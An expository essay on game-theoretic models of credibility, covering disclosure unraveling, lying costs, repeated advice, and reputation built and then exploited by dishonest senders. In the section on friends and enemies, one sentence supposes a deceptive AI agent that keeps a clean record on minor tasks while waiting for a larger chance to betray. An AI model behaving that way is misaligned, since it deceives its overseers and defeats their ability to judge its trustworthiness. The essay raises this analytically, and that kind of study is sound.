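Some claims are impossible to fake. A pianist can prove how well she plays by playing, although she can't prove that she isn't capable of better. A sender who can withhold proof but not forge it may end up revealing everything, because the receiver will take silence as a sign that he is hiding something unfavorable.

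Suppose an auditor has given the project a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the adviser can show the certificate or keep quiet. He wants the client to think the grade is as high as possible. If she inferred nothing from silence, she would assume the average grade of 3, so he would show her every 4 and 5. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so he would do better to show a 3 as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so he would also show a 2. He therefore stays silent only when the grade is 1, and the client takes silence to mean a 1. Economists call this *unraveling*.

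The argument requires her to know that the adviser has a certificate. Suppose instead that the auditor grades only half of the projects, and she can't tell which. If an adviser stays silent, she doesn't know whether he has no grade to show or is hiding a bad one. If advisers hide grades of 1 and 2, she estimates a silent adviser's project at about 2.6 on average. That is better for him than showing a 2 and worse than showing a 3, so he has no reason to change which grades he hides. His silence leads her to overestimate the worst projects, even though he has said nothing false.

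The client must also know what the adviser wants her to believe. Sobel notes that full disclosure depends on both sides ranking the possible facts in the same order, from worst news to best. If she does not know whether he wants her to spend more or less, she cannot tell which facts he would rather hide.

### Lying costs

Some claims fall between those a sender can fake without penalty and those nobody can fake. A sender can fake them, but only by incurring a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's game a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty may come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or the dislike of lying that experiments have found in many people.

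A dislike of lying limits exaggeration but doesn't end it, and the exaggeration that remains deceives nobody. Suppose the adviser rates projects on an unlimited scale and gains 1 for every point by which he raises the client's estimate. Exaggerating by x points loses him kx²/2, where k measures how much he minds lying. He exaggerates until one more point would lose him as much as it gains, which happens at x = 1/k. If k is 0.5, he adds 2 points and loses 1. The client knows this, subtracts 2 points and gets the right answer. He has lost 1 for nothing, but he can't stop, because if he told the truth she would still subtract 2 points and underrate the project. If he minds lying less and k falls to 0.1, he adds 10 points and loses 5, and she subtracts 10.

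In Kartik's model, as on most real scales, claims have an upper limit. Speakers with low values make inflated claims that the receiver can decode exactly. Those with high values run out of higher claims and bunch together on the top messages, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Claims approach the truth as the lying cost rises, though some bunching remains however high it gets. As the cost falls towards zero, exaggeration becomes extreme and most of the information disappears. Kartik's example is stock analysts whose firms also underwrite the companies they rate. The underwriting business gives them a reason to recommend the shares, while their pay and reputation reward accuracy, and their recommendations tend to be inflated.

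In the original example, the adviser can say only "good" or "bad", so he cannot exaggerate slightly. A lie gains him at most 1, so a penalty of at least 1 for lying keeps him honest. Suppose the penalty is 0.5. If the client funded everything he praised, he would praise everything. His praise can still influence her if he praises 3/7 of the bad projects along with the good ones, and she funds only half of what he praises. She is then indifferent between funding and rejecting a praised project. He is indifferent between lying and telling the truth about a bad one, because a lie gains him 0.5 on average and the penalty is 0.5. She funds 30% of projects, as she would with an honest adviser, but half of them are bad, so she gains nothing from the advice.

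The outcome also depends on what the sender is averse to doing. In Eilat and Neeman's model, he dislikes giving the receiver a different belief from the one she was entitled to expect. Their example is almost identical to the adviser's case, with a prior probability of one third. If the sender's aversion is moderate, he can be fully honest and gets his way one time in three. If it is unlimited, he earns the commitment payoff and gets his way two times in three, by calling half of the bad cases good. A sender who would never say anything false would get his way only one time in three.

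*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) compares penalties for false statements with penalties for misleading the listener when language describes the facts imperfectly. For example, a job applicant's grades only roughly reflect his ability. Heavy penalties for false statements make him report something close to his grades, which reduces exaggeration but passes on whatever is misleading about them. If he instead faces heavy penalties for misleading the employer, he corrects for what is misleading in his grades. His report is then more informative about his ability, but he also exaggerates more, by an amount the employer can predict and subtract.

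### Several speakers

In the original example, the client can't learn the truth by consulting a second adviser who wants the opposite of what the first wants. Suppose one adviser wants every project funded and the other wants none funded. If the project is bad and only the first adviser lies, the client hears "good" from the first and "bad" from the second. She hears the same if the project is good and only the second lies, so she can't tell which of them has lied. If she funds projects when the advisers disagree, the first will lie about bad ones, and if she doesn't, the second will lie about good ones.

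Advisers with opposing interests are more useful when they have evidence. If both have seen the auditor's certificate, one will show the client any good news and the other any bad news, so the client finds out even if one adviser stays silent.

Comparing statements can also work when each adviser disagrees with the client only slightly. In the $1 million budget example, one adviser might want her to spend $50,000 too much and the other $50,000 too little. She asks both for the exact figure. If they agree, she spends that amount. If they differ, she spends an amount more than $100,000 away from both figures. An adviser who lies while the other tells the truth then moves her further from what he wants, so both can be honest.

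This arrangement depends on both advisers knowing the exact figure. If each makes small errors, honest reports will almost never match, and the client would punish honest advisers. Lu (2017) finds that full revelation is impossible in equilibria that survive such errors. The advisers instead report only a range that contains the figure, as a single adviser does. The client does best to consult people whose biases are small and point in opposite directions.

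*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that adding advisers leads each one to reveal more in some settings and less in others, and that the receiver may be worse off overall where they reveal less.

The table sets out what makes a speaker believable under each of these conditions, and what destroys the effect.

| Condition | Why the receiver can believe the speaker | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
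| Shared interests | A lie would lead to a decision the speaker also dislikes | The speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts, or the receiver ignores all talk |
| Partly shared interests | The messages are so coarse that the next exaggeration would overshoot what the speaker wants | The bias is too large; in the budget example, a quarter of the range or more |
| Statements of intention | Once the listener believes the statement, the speaker does best by making it true | Breaking her word pays better, or she has already chosen and wants belief either way |
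| Costly signals | The signal costs a liar more than he gains from belief, and an honest sender less | A liar can afford the signal |
| Checkable claims | The speaker can't forge proof, and silence suggests bad news | The receiver doesn't know whether he has proof, or what he would want to hide |
| Lying costs | The cost limits exaggeration to an amount the receiver can predict and subtract | The cost is small compared with the gain, or claims bunch at the top of the scale |
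| Several speakers | Each reveals evidence the other would hide, or a mismatch exposes a lie | They have no evidence and want opposite decisions whatever the facts, or honest errors make their reports differ |

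## When does protecting a reputation make honesty pay?

Unlike a one-time client, a client who expects to keep dealing with her adviser can threaten to stop listening to him. She follows his advice until she catches him praising a bad project, and ignores him from then on. The threat is credible because ignoring him leads to a babbling equilibrium, in which his advice is uninformative and she has no reason to follow it.

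### The honesty condition

An honest adviser gets 30% of projects funded, so being believed is worth v = 0.3 to him in an average round. If he loses the client's trust, he loses v in the next round and in every round after that. At a discount factor of δ, this loss is worth v(δ + δ² + …) = vδ/(1 − δ) to him today. If a lie gains him g and the client detects it with probability d, he does best to tell the truth when

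g ≤ d · v · δ/(1 − δ)

Praising an ordinary bad project gains the adviser 1. If the client is certain to find out, he stays honest as long as δ is at least 0.77. If she finds out half the time, δ must be at least 0.87, and if she finds out one time in ten, at least 0.97. In that last case, even a perfectly patient adviser would lie if he faced more than a 3% chance each round of losing the client for some other reason.

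The table gives the largest lie he would refuse to tell, counting the gain from one ordinary funded project as 1.

| Discount factor | Detection certain | Detected half the time | Detected one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 2.85 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 14.85 | 2.97 |

With δ = 0.95 and certain detection, he refuses any lie worth up to 5.7 ordinary decisions and tells any lie worth more. He would look completely honest to a client who had never given him a large enough temptation.

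The condition has four parts, and a client may be able to change each of them. She can make the adviser more patient by making his position more secure, since an adviser who is about to retire or go bankrupt has little future income to protect. She can check his claims more often, and doubling the chance of detection doubles the largest gain from lying that he will turn down. She can make her trust more valuable to him by bringing him more business. She can also reduce his gain from each lie by splitting up decisions. At δ = 0.95 he would lie about a single decision worth 10 to him, but he would be honest about two decisions worth 5 each. This works only if she learns the result of the first before she makes the second, because otherwise he can lie about both and risk losing her trust only once.

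She can deter him without ignoring him forever. At δ = 0.95, if she always catches an ordinary lie, ignoring him for four rounds lowers his payoff by about 1.06, slightly more than he gains from the lie. If he would gain more from lying, she has to ignore him for longer, and if he would gain more than 5.7, even ignoring him forever won't deter him.

An adviser who hopes to tell a very profitable lie one day has more reason to protect his reputation than one who doesn't. Suppose that in one round out of a hundred the project is bad and would pay him 20. He will lie about that project, and the client will catch him and stop listening. Until then he earns an average of 0.5 per round, counting his chance of the large prize, and at δ = 0.95 his reputation is worth about 8.0 to him instead of 5.7. He therefore refuses some lies that he would tell without that prospect. His praise is true 97% of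 the time, and the client does better on average by following his advice, even if she would lose 20 on the project that pays him 20.

### Friends and enemies

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models how a sender can build trust and then exploit it. The receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants her to make the wrong decision. He can show that he is reliable only through his actions. A friend tells the truth. An enemy also starts by giving accurate, valuable advice so that she will believe him later. When the stakes are high enough, he lies, and she does not trust him again. Sobel calls this *cashing in* on a reputation.

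Later work uses the broader terms *honest type*, for a sender who will not lie, and *opportunistic type*, for one who lies whenever that maximizes his total payoff. The receiver cannot tell at first which type she faces.

How much a listener learns from good advice depends on what an enemy would have said in the same situation. Suppose she thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who lies half the time. One true statement raises the probability that he is a friend to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. But if an enemy would always tell the truth about small matters while waiting for a large one to lie about, she learns nothing from true statements about small matters, and after a hundred of them she should still think the chances are even. Likewise, an AI agent's spotless record on minor tasks is no evidence that it is trustworthy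 if a deceptive agent would have behaved the same way.

In equilibrium, some enemies lie early and others wait for a large decision, at least if receivers understand their incentives. If all enemies waited for the same decision, receivers would believe everyone beforehand and become suspicious when it arrived. An enemy would then do better to lie earlier, while receivers still trusted him. Because some enemies lie early, each honest round is weak evidence that the sender is a friend.

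Real receivers are less careful than this. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had people play a version of Sobel's game in which one early round counted several times as much as any other. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests opposed the receiver's told the truth until the important round and then lied. In equilibrium, at most 18% of them would have done this, and they would have earned no more than senders who lied earlier. In the experiment, senders who used this strategy earned more than those who used others, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the important round. Receivers seem to have trusted senders for telling the truth before that round, even though a sender with opposing interests gave up very little by doing so.

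Wartime intelligence services have used the same tactic. When the Germans took over the radio transmissions of a Soviet spy network in the Second World War, they at first kept sending Moscow accurate information, apparently to preserve its trust for a more important deception. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a related pattern in a model of espionage where everyone knows the spy is an enemy. The target doesn't know whether the spy has a secret source, so the spy leaves its information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly.

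### The last round

The honesty condition assumes that there is always some chance of another round. Suppose instead that the adviser and the client both know they will part after ten rounds, and that she is certain he is opportunistic. The tenth round is then a single exchange, so he praises every project and she ignores him. This means he has no trust to lose in the ninth round, and he praises every project then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so she never listens to him.

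The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a different setting, the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The store loses money if it fights a rival with price cuts, but doing so might frighten off the next one. In the last town the store has no later rival to frighten off, so it will not fight there, and by the same backward reasoning it will not fight anywhere. Selten still thought a real store would fight early rivals.

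In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that a little doubt about a chain store's motives is enough to explain why it would fight rivals in one town after another. Suppose that a rival gains 0.5 by opening a shop if the store leaves it alone and loses 0.5 if the store fights, and that rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store, one that doesn't enjoy fighting, now has a reason to fight, because backing down even once would show everyone that it is ordinary. When n towns remain, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the store enjoys fighting is above 0.5ⁿ. This threshold is 6.25% with four towns left and 12.5% with three, so all the rivals stay out until only three towns are left, whether there were ten towns at the start or a thousand.

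Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming that rivals slightly doubt whether they understand the store's behavior. This doubt makes the store's past behavior a guide to its future behavior. Without it, a rival who had watched the store fight in every previous town would still expect it not to fight in the next. When rivals have some doubt, a reputation is worth more the longer the series of towns and the more patient the store.

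For the adviser, condemning a bad project is the equivalent of fighting: it costs him 1 now and preserves the possibility that he is the honest type. Suppose the client thinks there is a 60% chance that he is. Even if an opportunistic adviser would praise everything, she follows his praise, because she needs to be only 4/7 (about 57%) sure that he is honest. An opportunistic adviser with δ = 0.95 who will leave after ten rounds then behaves as follows:

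- In round 10, he praises every project.
- In round 9, he also praises every project, because a lie gains him 1 and the trust he loses is worth only 0.95.
- In rounds 1 to 8, he tells the truth. Even in round 8, keeping her trust is worth about 1.22 to him.

The client gets eight rounds of honest advice from an adviser who would have been useless to her if she had known his type. If she had trusted him less at the start, he would first have had to earn her trust by telling the truth when she thought he might well lie.

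### Honest mistakes as cover

So far, one false statement has been enough to expose a liar. But honest advisers make mistakes, and a client may not be able to tell a mistake from a lie. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992) extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as corporate insiders and financial gurus. These senders can move an asset's price with misleading announcements. Because even an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

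In the adviser example, suppose an honest adviser recognizes every good project but mistakes one bad project in ten for a good one. He then praises a bad project in 7% of rounds. A client who stopped listening to him after the first failure would do so after about 14 rounds on average, though he had never lied. To keep an honest adviser longer, she has to forgive some failures, and that gives an opportunistic adviser room to lie.

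Suppose the client starts out 90% sure that her adviser is honest. If the only other possibility she considers is that he is a habitual liar, one failed project cuts her confidence to 47%. But if the other possibility is an adviser who makes the same mistakes as an honest one and also lies about one in five of the bad projects he recognizes, her confidence falls only to 76%. Five warnings about bad projects then bring it back to about 91%. If he keeps lying at this rate, his lies will reduce her confidence more in the long run than his warnings can restore it, so he has to be honest for some periods. How often he can lie and still be believed is a separate question, but he clearly has options besides permanent honesty and a single betrayal.

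Mistakes reduce d in the honesty condition. Even if the client always sees that a project has failed, a liar is deterred only by the chance that she will blame him for it. Benabou and Laroque conclude that it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders where the public can't easily verify whether announcements are truthful. This reduces the prize, since an insider who can't trade gains less from moving the price.

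### When a good reputation requires a lie

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser less honest. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) examines an adviser who wants exactly what the client wants but knows the client may suspect him of bias. In one example, a financial adviser's client cannot tell whether he is trying to help her or to unload surplus stock.

Suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and an adviser of either kind can predict which with 90% accuracy. The client thinks there is a 50% chance that he is honest. A biased adviser always tells her to buy. If an honest adviser simply reported what he thought, her opinion of him would change as follows:

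| What he says | How the asset does | Her belief that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | Well or badly | 100% |
| Buy | Well | 47% |
| Buy | Badly | 9% |

Recommending the asset damages his reputation even when he turns out to be right, because a biased adviser would have said the same. This matters to him because she will give his next recommendation less weight. That recommendation to buy would make her 90% confident in the asset if she were certain he was honest, but only 62% confident if she thought there was a 47% chance he was. So he has a reason to warn her against an asset he believes in, just so that she will listen to him later.

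If an honest adviser often warns against an asset to protect his reputation, his warnings become less informative. Recommending the asset also becomes more damaging to an adviser's reputation, so a biased adviser recommends it less often. Morris proves that when an honest adviser cares enough about future decisions compared with the present one, neither kind of adviser conveys any information in equilibrium. Patience makes the adviser in the honesty condition more truthful, but here it can make him less truthful.

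A client can still benefit from keeping track of an adviser's past advice. In Morris's model, she gains because a biased adviser restrains himself and because she learns something about whom to trust, but she loses when an honest adviser distorts his advice. Any of these three effects can be the largest.

The distortion also depends on which kind of bad adviser the client fears. Morris considered several kinds in an earlier draft (1997). If the client fears an enemy like Sobel's, who has no fixed bias and wants her to be wrong, an honest adviser protects his reputation by telling the truth. If she fears an honest but incompetent adviser, a competent one may keep quiet about surprising findings, since incompetent advisers report surprising things more often.

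In the draft, an honest adviser who fears looking biased distorts his advice on small matters but still tells the truth when the current decision is important enough. Sobel's enemy is honest about small matters and lies about large ones, so a client who judges her advisers only by small decisions could prefer the enemy.

### Starting small

A client can limit her risk by trusting a new adviser with small decisions before larger ones, so that an enemy who betrays her early does little harm. But the enemy can see what she is doing, and if the stakes rise quickly, he will wait to betray her until they are higher.

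Suppose an enemy gains nothing from giving good advice and can betray the client once, for a gain equal to that round's stakes. He gains by waiting another round if the next round's stakes, multiplied by δ, are larger than the current ones. At δ = 0.95, he waits if the stakes grow by more than about 5.3% per round. If the client starts at 1 and doubles the stakes each round, she reaches 100 in seven rounds, but an enemy will still be able to betray her then. If she raises them by 5% each round, he betrays her immediately and she loses only 1, but she needs about 95 rounds to reach 100 with an honest adviser. Starting small can expose an enemy before he does much damage only if she raises the stakes slowly, and the more patient he is, the more slowly she must raise them.

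Rising stakes can also do the opposite and keep an unreliable partner cooperating. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a case in which the receiver's motives are in doubt. For example, a manufacturer that knows more about demand than a retailer might recommend prices without knowing whether the retailer shares its interests. If the retailer uses the information only for its own benefit, the manufacturer will stop providing it.

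When the possible conflict of interest is large, the equilibrium that is best for both sides starts with small stakes and increases them over time. A biased receiver acts against its immediate interest in some early rounds because it wants accurate information later, when the stakes are higher. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the stakes at the start and the faster they grow.

In Atakan and colleagues' model, neither the sender nor the receiver wants a biased receiver exposed at once, because the sender would then stop telling it anything, and the sender prefers informing even a biased receiver to not communicating. The client whose partner may be an enemy has no such reason to keep him. She wants stakes that grow slowly enough for a bad partner to reveal himself, while the sender benefits when they grow fast enough to make a bad partner behave well.

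### A reputation for keeping promises

An agent can have a reputation for honesty itself rather than for any particular kind of conduct. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a firm that deals with a long series of customers, each of whom buys at most once. In each round the firm privately learns its costs, announces the quality it intends to supply, and then supplies either high or low quality. The customer hears the current announcement and knows whether the firm kept its word in each earlier round. An honest firm chooses its announcements strategically but keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic firm says and does whatever pays best.

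In their main example, high quality is cheap to produce in half of the rounds and expensive in the other half. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's:

| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, when cheap | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High quality, when expensive | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low quality, at any time | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A firm known for always supplying high quality would earn 1 in half of the rounds and lose 1 in the others, for an average of 0. A firm known for keeping its word could promise high quality only when it was cheap, and admit to low quality otherwise. It would earn 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5. This is its commitment payoff, excluding rules that involve deliberate randomness.

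There is reason to think a patient firm can be sure of earning that much, even if customers start out suspicious. The adviser example shows why. Suppose the client thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is honest, and that neither type ever condemns a good project. If she ignores his praise, she must believe that he would praise more than 3/7 of bad projects, and so would condemn fewer than 4/7 of them. An honest adviser would condemn them all. Each warning he gives while she distrusts him therefore multiplies her belief that he is honest by at least 7/4, and eight warnings are enough to make her listen. Since 70% of projects are bad, an adviser who condemns every bad one needs about 11 rounds on average to give eight warnings. If he is patient, the income he loses in those rounds matters little compared with all the income that follows.

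Unlike the adviser, an honest firm can choose what to promise, and this can prevent it from benefiting from a reputation for honesty. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes an equilibrium in which every firm announces low quality and supplies it, and nobody buys. Customers believe that only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality, so making that promise would not help an honest firm win their trust. Because no firm makes the promise, customers never discover that their belief is wrong. Honest and opportunistic firms both earn 0, however patient they are.

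This equilibrium disappears if customers are unsure what the firm can do. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may make bad work too risky. If high quality is sometimes the firm's only option, an honest firm must sometimes promise it, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. They must either believe it or learn something when the firm keeps it. In the 2020 version, if each round has a 1% chance of allowing only high quality and a 1% chance of allowing only low quality, a patient firm of either type earns at least 0.46 in every equilibrium, close to the 0.5 it could earn by commitment.

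The result guarantees that an opportunistic firm can earn this much by keeping its word, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm will do so, because it may have found a more profitable strategy.

The firm must also usually know what it can deliver when it makes a promise. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, which in 1992 promised to share its domestic profits with its workers and then lost the money in foreign operations. If customers can't distinguish such accidents from dishonesty, frequent accidents destroy an honest firm's reputation. Occasional errors in the record of kept and broken promises do less damage, because customers can still learn from the record over time.

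Giving customers more information can hurt the firm. If they see everything the firm has announced and done, instead of only whether its actions matched its announcements, an opportunistic firm that wants to seem honest must keep its word and also make the announcements an honest firm would make. Those announcements may cost it money, because an honest firm may have different interests. In one example, the firm earns 1.75 per round in some equilibria, though it could earn nearly 2 by committing to a strategy.

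The guarantee also fails when the customer doesn't know which action would be good for her. Suppose a heating engineer always keeps his promise to replace a boiler, but only he knows whether it needs replacing. His perfect record gives the customer no reason to hire him. In an example of this kind, Fudenberg and colleagues find an equilibrium in which customers never buy and the firm earns 0 instead of 2, even if it is extremely patient. To earn the customer's trust, the engineer would also need a reputation for telling the truth about whether boilers need replacing.

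## How often can a speaker lie and still be believed?

The fear of losing future business can keep the adviser honest, which gives him an influence of 0.3. Could the same fear also limit him to praising 3/7 of bad projects, which would give him his commitment payoff of 0.6?

The models that address this question replace the single client with a long line of clients, and a patient adviser meets a new one each round. Each client cares only about her own project, but she can see what the adviser told every earlier client and whether each of those projects was good, including the ones nobody funded.

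### Why a known opportunist gains nothing by lying

If the clients know the adviser's motives, he cannot average more than 0.3 per round, however patient he is. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows the general result behind this limit, which is that a long-lived player can earn less when his best strategy involves random choices and others see only his actions, not the probabilities behind them.

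In any round, the client either ignores the adviser's praise, so that he earns nothing, or is prepared to follow it. She will follow it only if he sometimes condemns bad projects, since otherwise his praise would leave her only 30% confident that a project is good. He will condemn a bad project only if that is worth at least as much to him in the long run as praising it. So an adviser who condemned every bad project when the client was prepared to follow his praise would do just as well overall as one who sometimes lied. But that adviser gets only good projects funded, and they make up 30% of the total.

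A lie earns the adviser 1 immediately, so it must cost him 1 in later income, or he would lie every time. A very patient adviser loses 0.3 in each round that clients ignore him, so they must ignore him for about 3.3 rounds after each lie. At a lying rate of 3/7, he lies in 30% of the rounds in which clients listen, so they ignore him in as many rounds as they believe him. Clients fund 60% of projects when they listen, which is half the time, so they fund 30% overall. They earn nothing on average, whereas an honest adviser would have earned them 0.3 each.

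Clients have to punish a speaker even when he keeps to the agreed rate of lying, because they can't tell whether a single lie was one he was allowed. Counting his lies over many rounds doesn't solve the problem, because if he had told fewer than he was allowed, the next client would know he could lie again within his allowance and would ignore him.

A client who stayed with him for years could do better by funding a project in a round when she knew he would praise anything, in return for honest advice in other rounds. A client who will never meet him again has no reason to do that. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin also found that the loss disappears if the long-lived player cares only about his average payoff over an infinite number of rounds, but remains if he discounts the future even slightly.

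Errors in the record reduce the adviser's income further, as Fudenberg and Levine found for games of this kind in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994). Suppose clients' reviews misreport the quality of one project in ten. A lie then leads to a bad review only 90% of the time, so each bad review must cost the adviser about 1.11. An honest adviser also gets bad reviews for one in ten of the good projects he praises, which lowers his average income from 0.3 to about 0.27.

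### Doubt about the adviser's scruples

The negative result assumes that clients know exactly what the adviser wants. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, relaxes this assumption by adding to the adviser example a lying cost, c, that only the adviser knows. He incurs it whenever he misdescribes a project. The cost is constant and is measured as a fraction of what he gains from funding. Pei first assumes that c is below 1 for every possible adviser, so any of them would lie to a client who took his word.

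The highest average payoff that a very patient adviser can earn in equilibrium is

p × {1 + (c₁ − c) / (2p + c₁(1 − 2p))}

Here p is the probability that a project is good, c is the adviser's own lying cost, and c₁ is the highest lying cost that clients think he might have. For an adviser with no lying cost, and with p = 0.3, the formula gives these results:

| Highest lying cost clients think possible (c₁) | Best average payoff of an adviser with no lying cost | Share of rounds in which clients ignore him |
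|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Approaching 1 | 0.60 | Approaching 0% |

In the top row, where everyone knows that he loses nothing by lying, he could earn the same 0.30 by always telling the truth. In the other rows, he earns more by lying selectively.

Two limits produce these numbers. While clients listen, the adviser can't lie about more than 3/7 of bad projects for long, because they learn his habits from the record. The adviser with the highest possible lying cost can't average more than 0.3, because he has nobody more trustworthy to imitate.

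Suppose the highest possible cost of a lie is 0.5. An unscrupulous adviser earns 0.6 in each round when clients listen. A scrupulous adviser who copied him would lie in 30% of those rounds and earn 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. Since that is more than the 0.3 he earns without copying, clients must ignore the unscrupulous adviser often enough to make copying unattractive. The unscrupulous adviser keeps praising everything while clients ignore him and loses nothing by it, but a scrupulous adviser who did the same would lose 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 per round. If clients listen in about 81% of rounds, the copier would average exactly 0.3, and the unscrupulous adviser averages 0.49.

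Selective lying pays because clients are unsure how much the adviser minds lying. They can be sure he isn't honest, as long as they think lying might bother him almost as much as getting a project funded would please him. The formula doesn't include the probability that he is this scrupulous. If that probability is small, he needs longer to build a reputation, but a patient enough adviser loses little from the delay. The benefit goes to advisers who mind lying less than clients think they might. If c₁ is 0.9, an adviser whose own cost is 0.5 can average 0.425 after subtracting the cost of his lies, while one whose cost is 0.9 still gets 0.3.

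The formula gives the adviser's best case. The same game has other equilibria in which he earns less, and the model doesn't guarantee that he and his clients will reach the one he prefers. Pei calls the result a "proof of concept" because it covers a special class of games. But in an earlier draft, *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), he finds that his main conclusions still hold if an adviser minds only the lies that harm somebody.

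### Spending and rebuilding a reputation

An unscrupulous adviser can earn more than 0.3 only by lying while clients trust him, and by lying more often than a scrupulous adviser would. Each lie therefore gives clients some evidence that he is unscrupulous. A patient adviser must tell very many of these lies to raise his long-run average earnings, so it is not obvious how he avoids exposure.

A single lie doesn't expose an unscrupulous adviser, because a scrupulous one sometimes lies too. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs for these two kinds of adviser, clients begin by following the advice they get. Both kinds praise some bad projects, but the unscrupulous one does so more often. An adviser's reputation, meaning clients' belief that he is scrupulous, therefore rises when he warns them about a bad project and falls when he praises one. It doesn't change when a project is good, because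 both kinds praise good projects.

Clients will follow his praise only if they expect him to warn them about at least 4/7 of bad projects. By Bayes' rule, the reputation he loses from a lie must then be at least 4/3 of what he gains from a warning. Suppose he loses four points for each lie and gains three for each warning. If he lies about three of every seven bad projects, he loses twelve points and gains twelve. If he lies less often, his reputation grows.

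The unscrupulous adviser praises any bad project once clients are almost certain that he is scrupulous. They follow his praise because they think a scrupulous adviser would probably have warned them. His reputation then falls, and he rebuilds it with further warnings before exploiting it again, whereas Sobel's enemy can do so only once.

The cycle eventually ends, though it can last longer if the adviser is more patient. Each lie reduces the future income he can earn in equilibrium, and once he has told too many, clients listen to him only in rounds when he is honest. The cycle also ends if he gives a warning when his reputation is at its peak, since only a scrupulous adviser would do so.

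A similar pattern appears when receivers learn from past behavior by a simple rule instead of reasoning about the sender's incentives. In *Fooling some of the people some of the time*, a long-lived sender builds his reputation when it is below a certain level and exploits it when it is above, so it swings around that level. If a public relations professional can influence which past events receivers sample, a patient sender behaves worse and an impatient one behaves better.

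In Pei's best equilibria, how often an adviser lies about bad projects depends on his record. Suppose instead that an adviser whose lying cost was almost 1 lied about a fixed share of them, whatever had happened before. He would have to be indifferent between lying and telling the truth in every round, so lying about every bad project would earn him the same 0.3 as constant honesty. An adviser with no lying cost who also lied about every bad project would avoid a lying cost of almost 1 in 70% of rounds. He would therefore average almost 1, which is impossible because no adviser can average more than 0.6.

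### How a possible saint can hurt a liar

As with the chain store, doubt can help an opportunist, because clients may listen to an adviser who might always be honest. But if clients think the adviser must be either an opportunist without scruples or someone who never lies, an opportunist's first lie exposes him, and Pei shows that he can't average more than about 0.3.

An opportunist needs clients to believe that a more principled adviser might also lie. Pei calls an adviser *ethical* if his lying cost is above 1, so that he would rather lose the funding than lie for it. If clients think the only possible ethical adviser has a lying cost of 1.5, an opportunist can earn close to 0.6 in some equilibrium, because the ethical adviser sometimes lies and a lie therefore does not prove that the adviser is an opportunist. If clients also think the adviser could have a lying cost of 10, the opportunist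 cannot get close to 0.6 in any equilibrium.

The opportunist loses his cover because the moderately ethical adviser won't lie often enough to provide it. To do so, the moderately ethical adviser would have to lie on 3/7 of bad projects, which would leave him with 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.15 per round. Copying the near-saint would guarantee him at least 0.23. If he loses 1.5 per lie, the cover disappears once clients think it possible that an adviser loses more than 4 per lie.

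The better outcome for the opportunist requires clients to treat a principled adviser worse after he warns them about a bad project than after he lies about one, since otherwise the principled adviser would never lie. Real clients seem unlikely to behave this way.

The near-saint does no harm if the adviser can talk about himself as well as about projects. In another of Pei's equilibria, the adviser says at the start whether he is ethical. An adviser who says he is gives honest advice from then on, and clients follow it. One who admits he is not goes through the cycle of spending and rebuilding. An opportunist has no reason to claim to be ethical, because he would then have to stay honest and would earn 0.3, and he can earn more by admitting that he is not. To earn close to 0.6, he still needs clients to think that his lying cost might be close to 1.

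### A reputation for lying at a fixed rate

Clients might instead suspect that the adviser follows a fixed rule, such as praising every good project and 20% of the bad ones. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) discusses institutions such as central banks, which may become known for softening what they reveal. It quotes Alan Greenspan, who told a congressional subcommittee in 1987 that as a central banker he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence".

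If there is any chance that the adviser follows such a rule, a patient opportunist can imitate it until clients expect him to behave that way. He is then sure of earning about as much as the rule would, which is 0.44 if it praises 20% of bad projects and 0.59 if it praises 42%. This guarantee is stronger than Pei's because it holds in every equilibrium. But it assumes clients think the adviser might be someone who lies at random, at a set rate, regardless of what he gains. Pei doubts that any reasonable preferences would lead a person to do this. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) offers another way to justify some commitment payoffs through reputation, for senders with a small lying cost.

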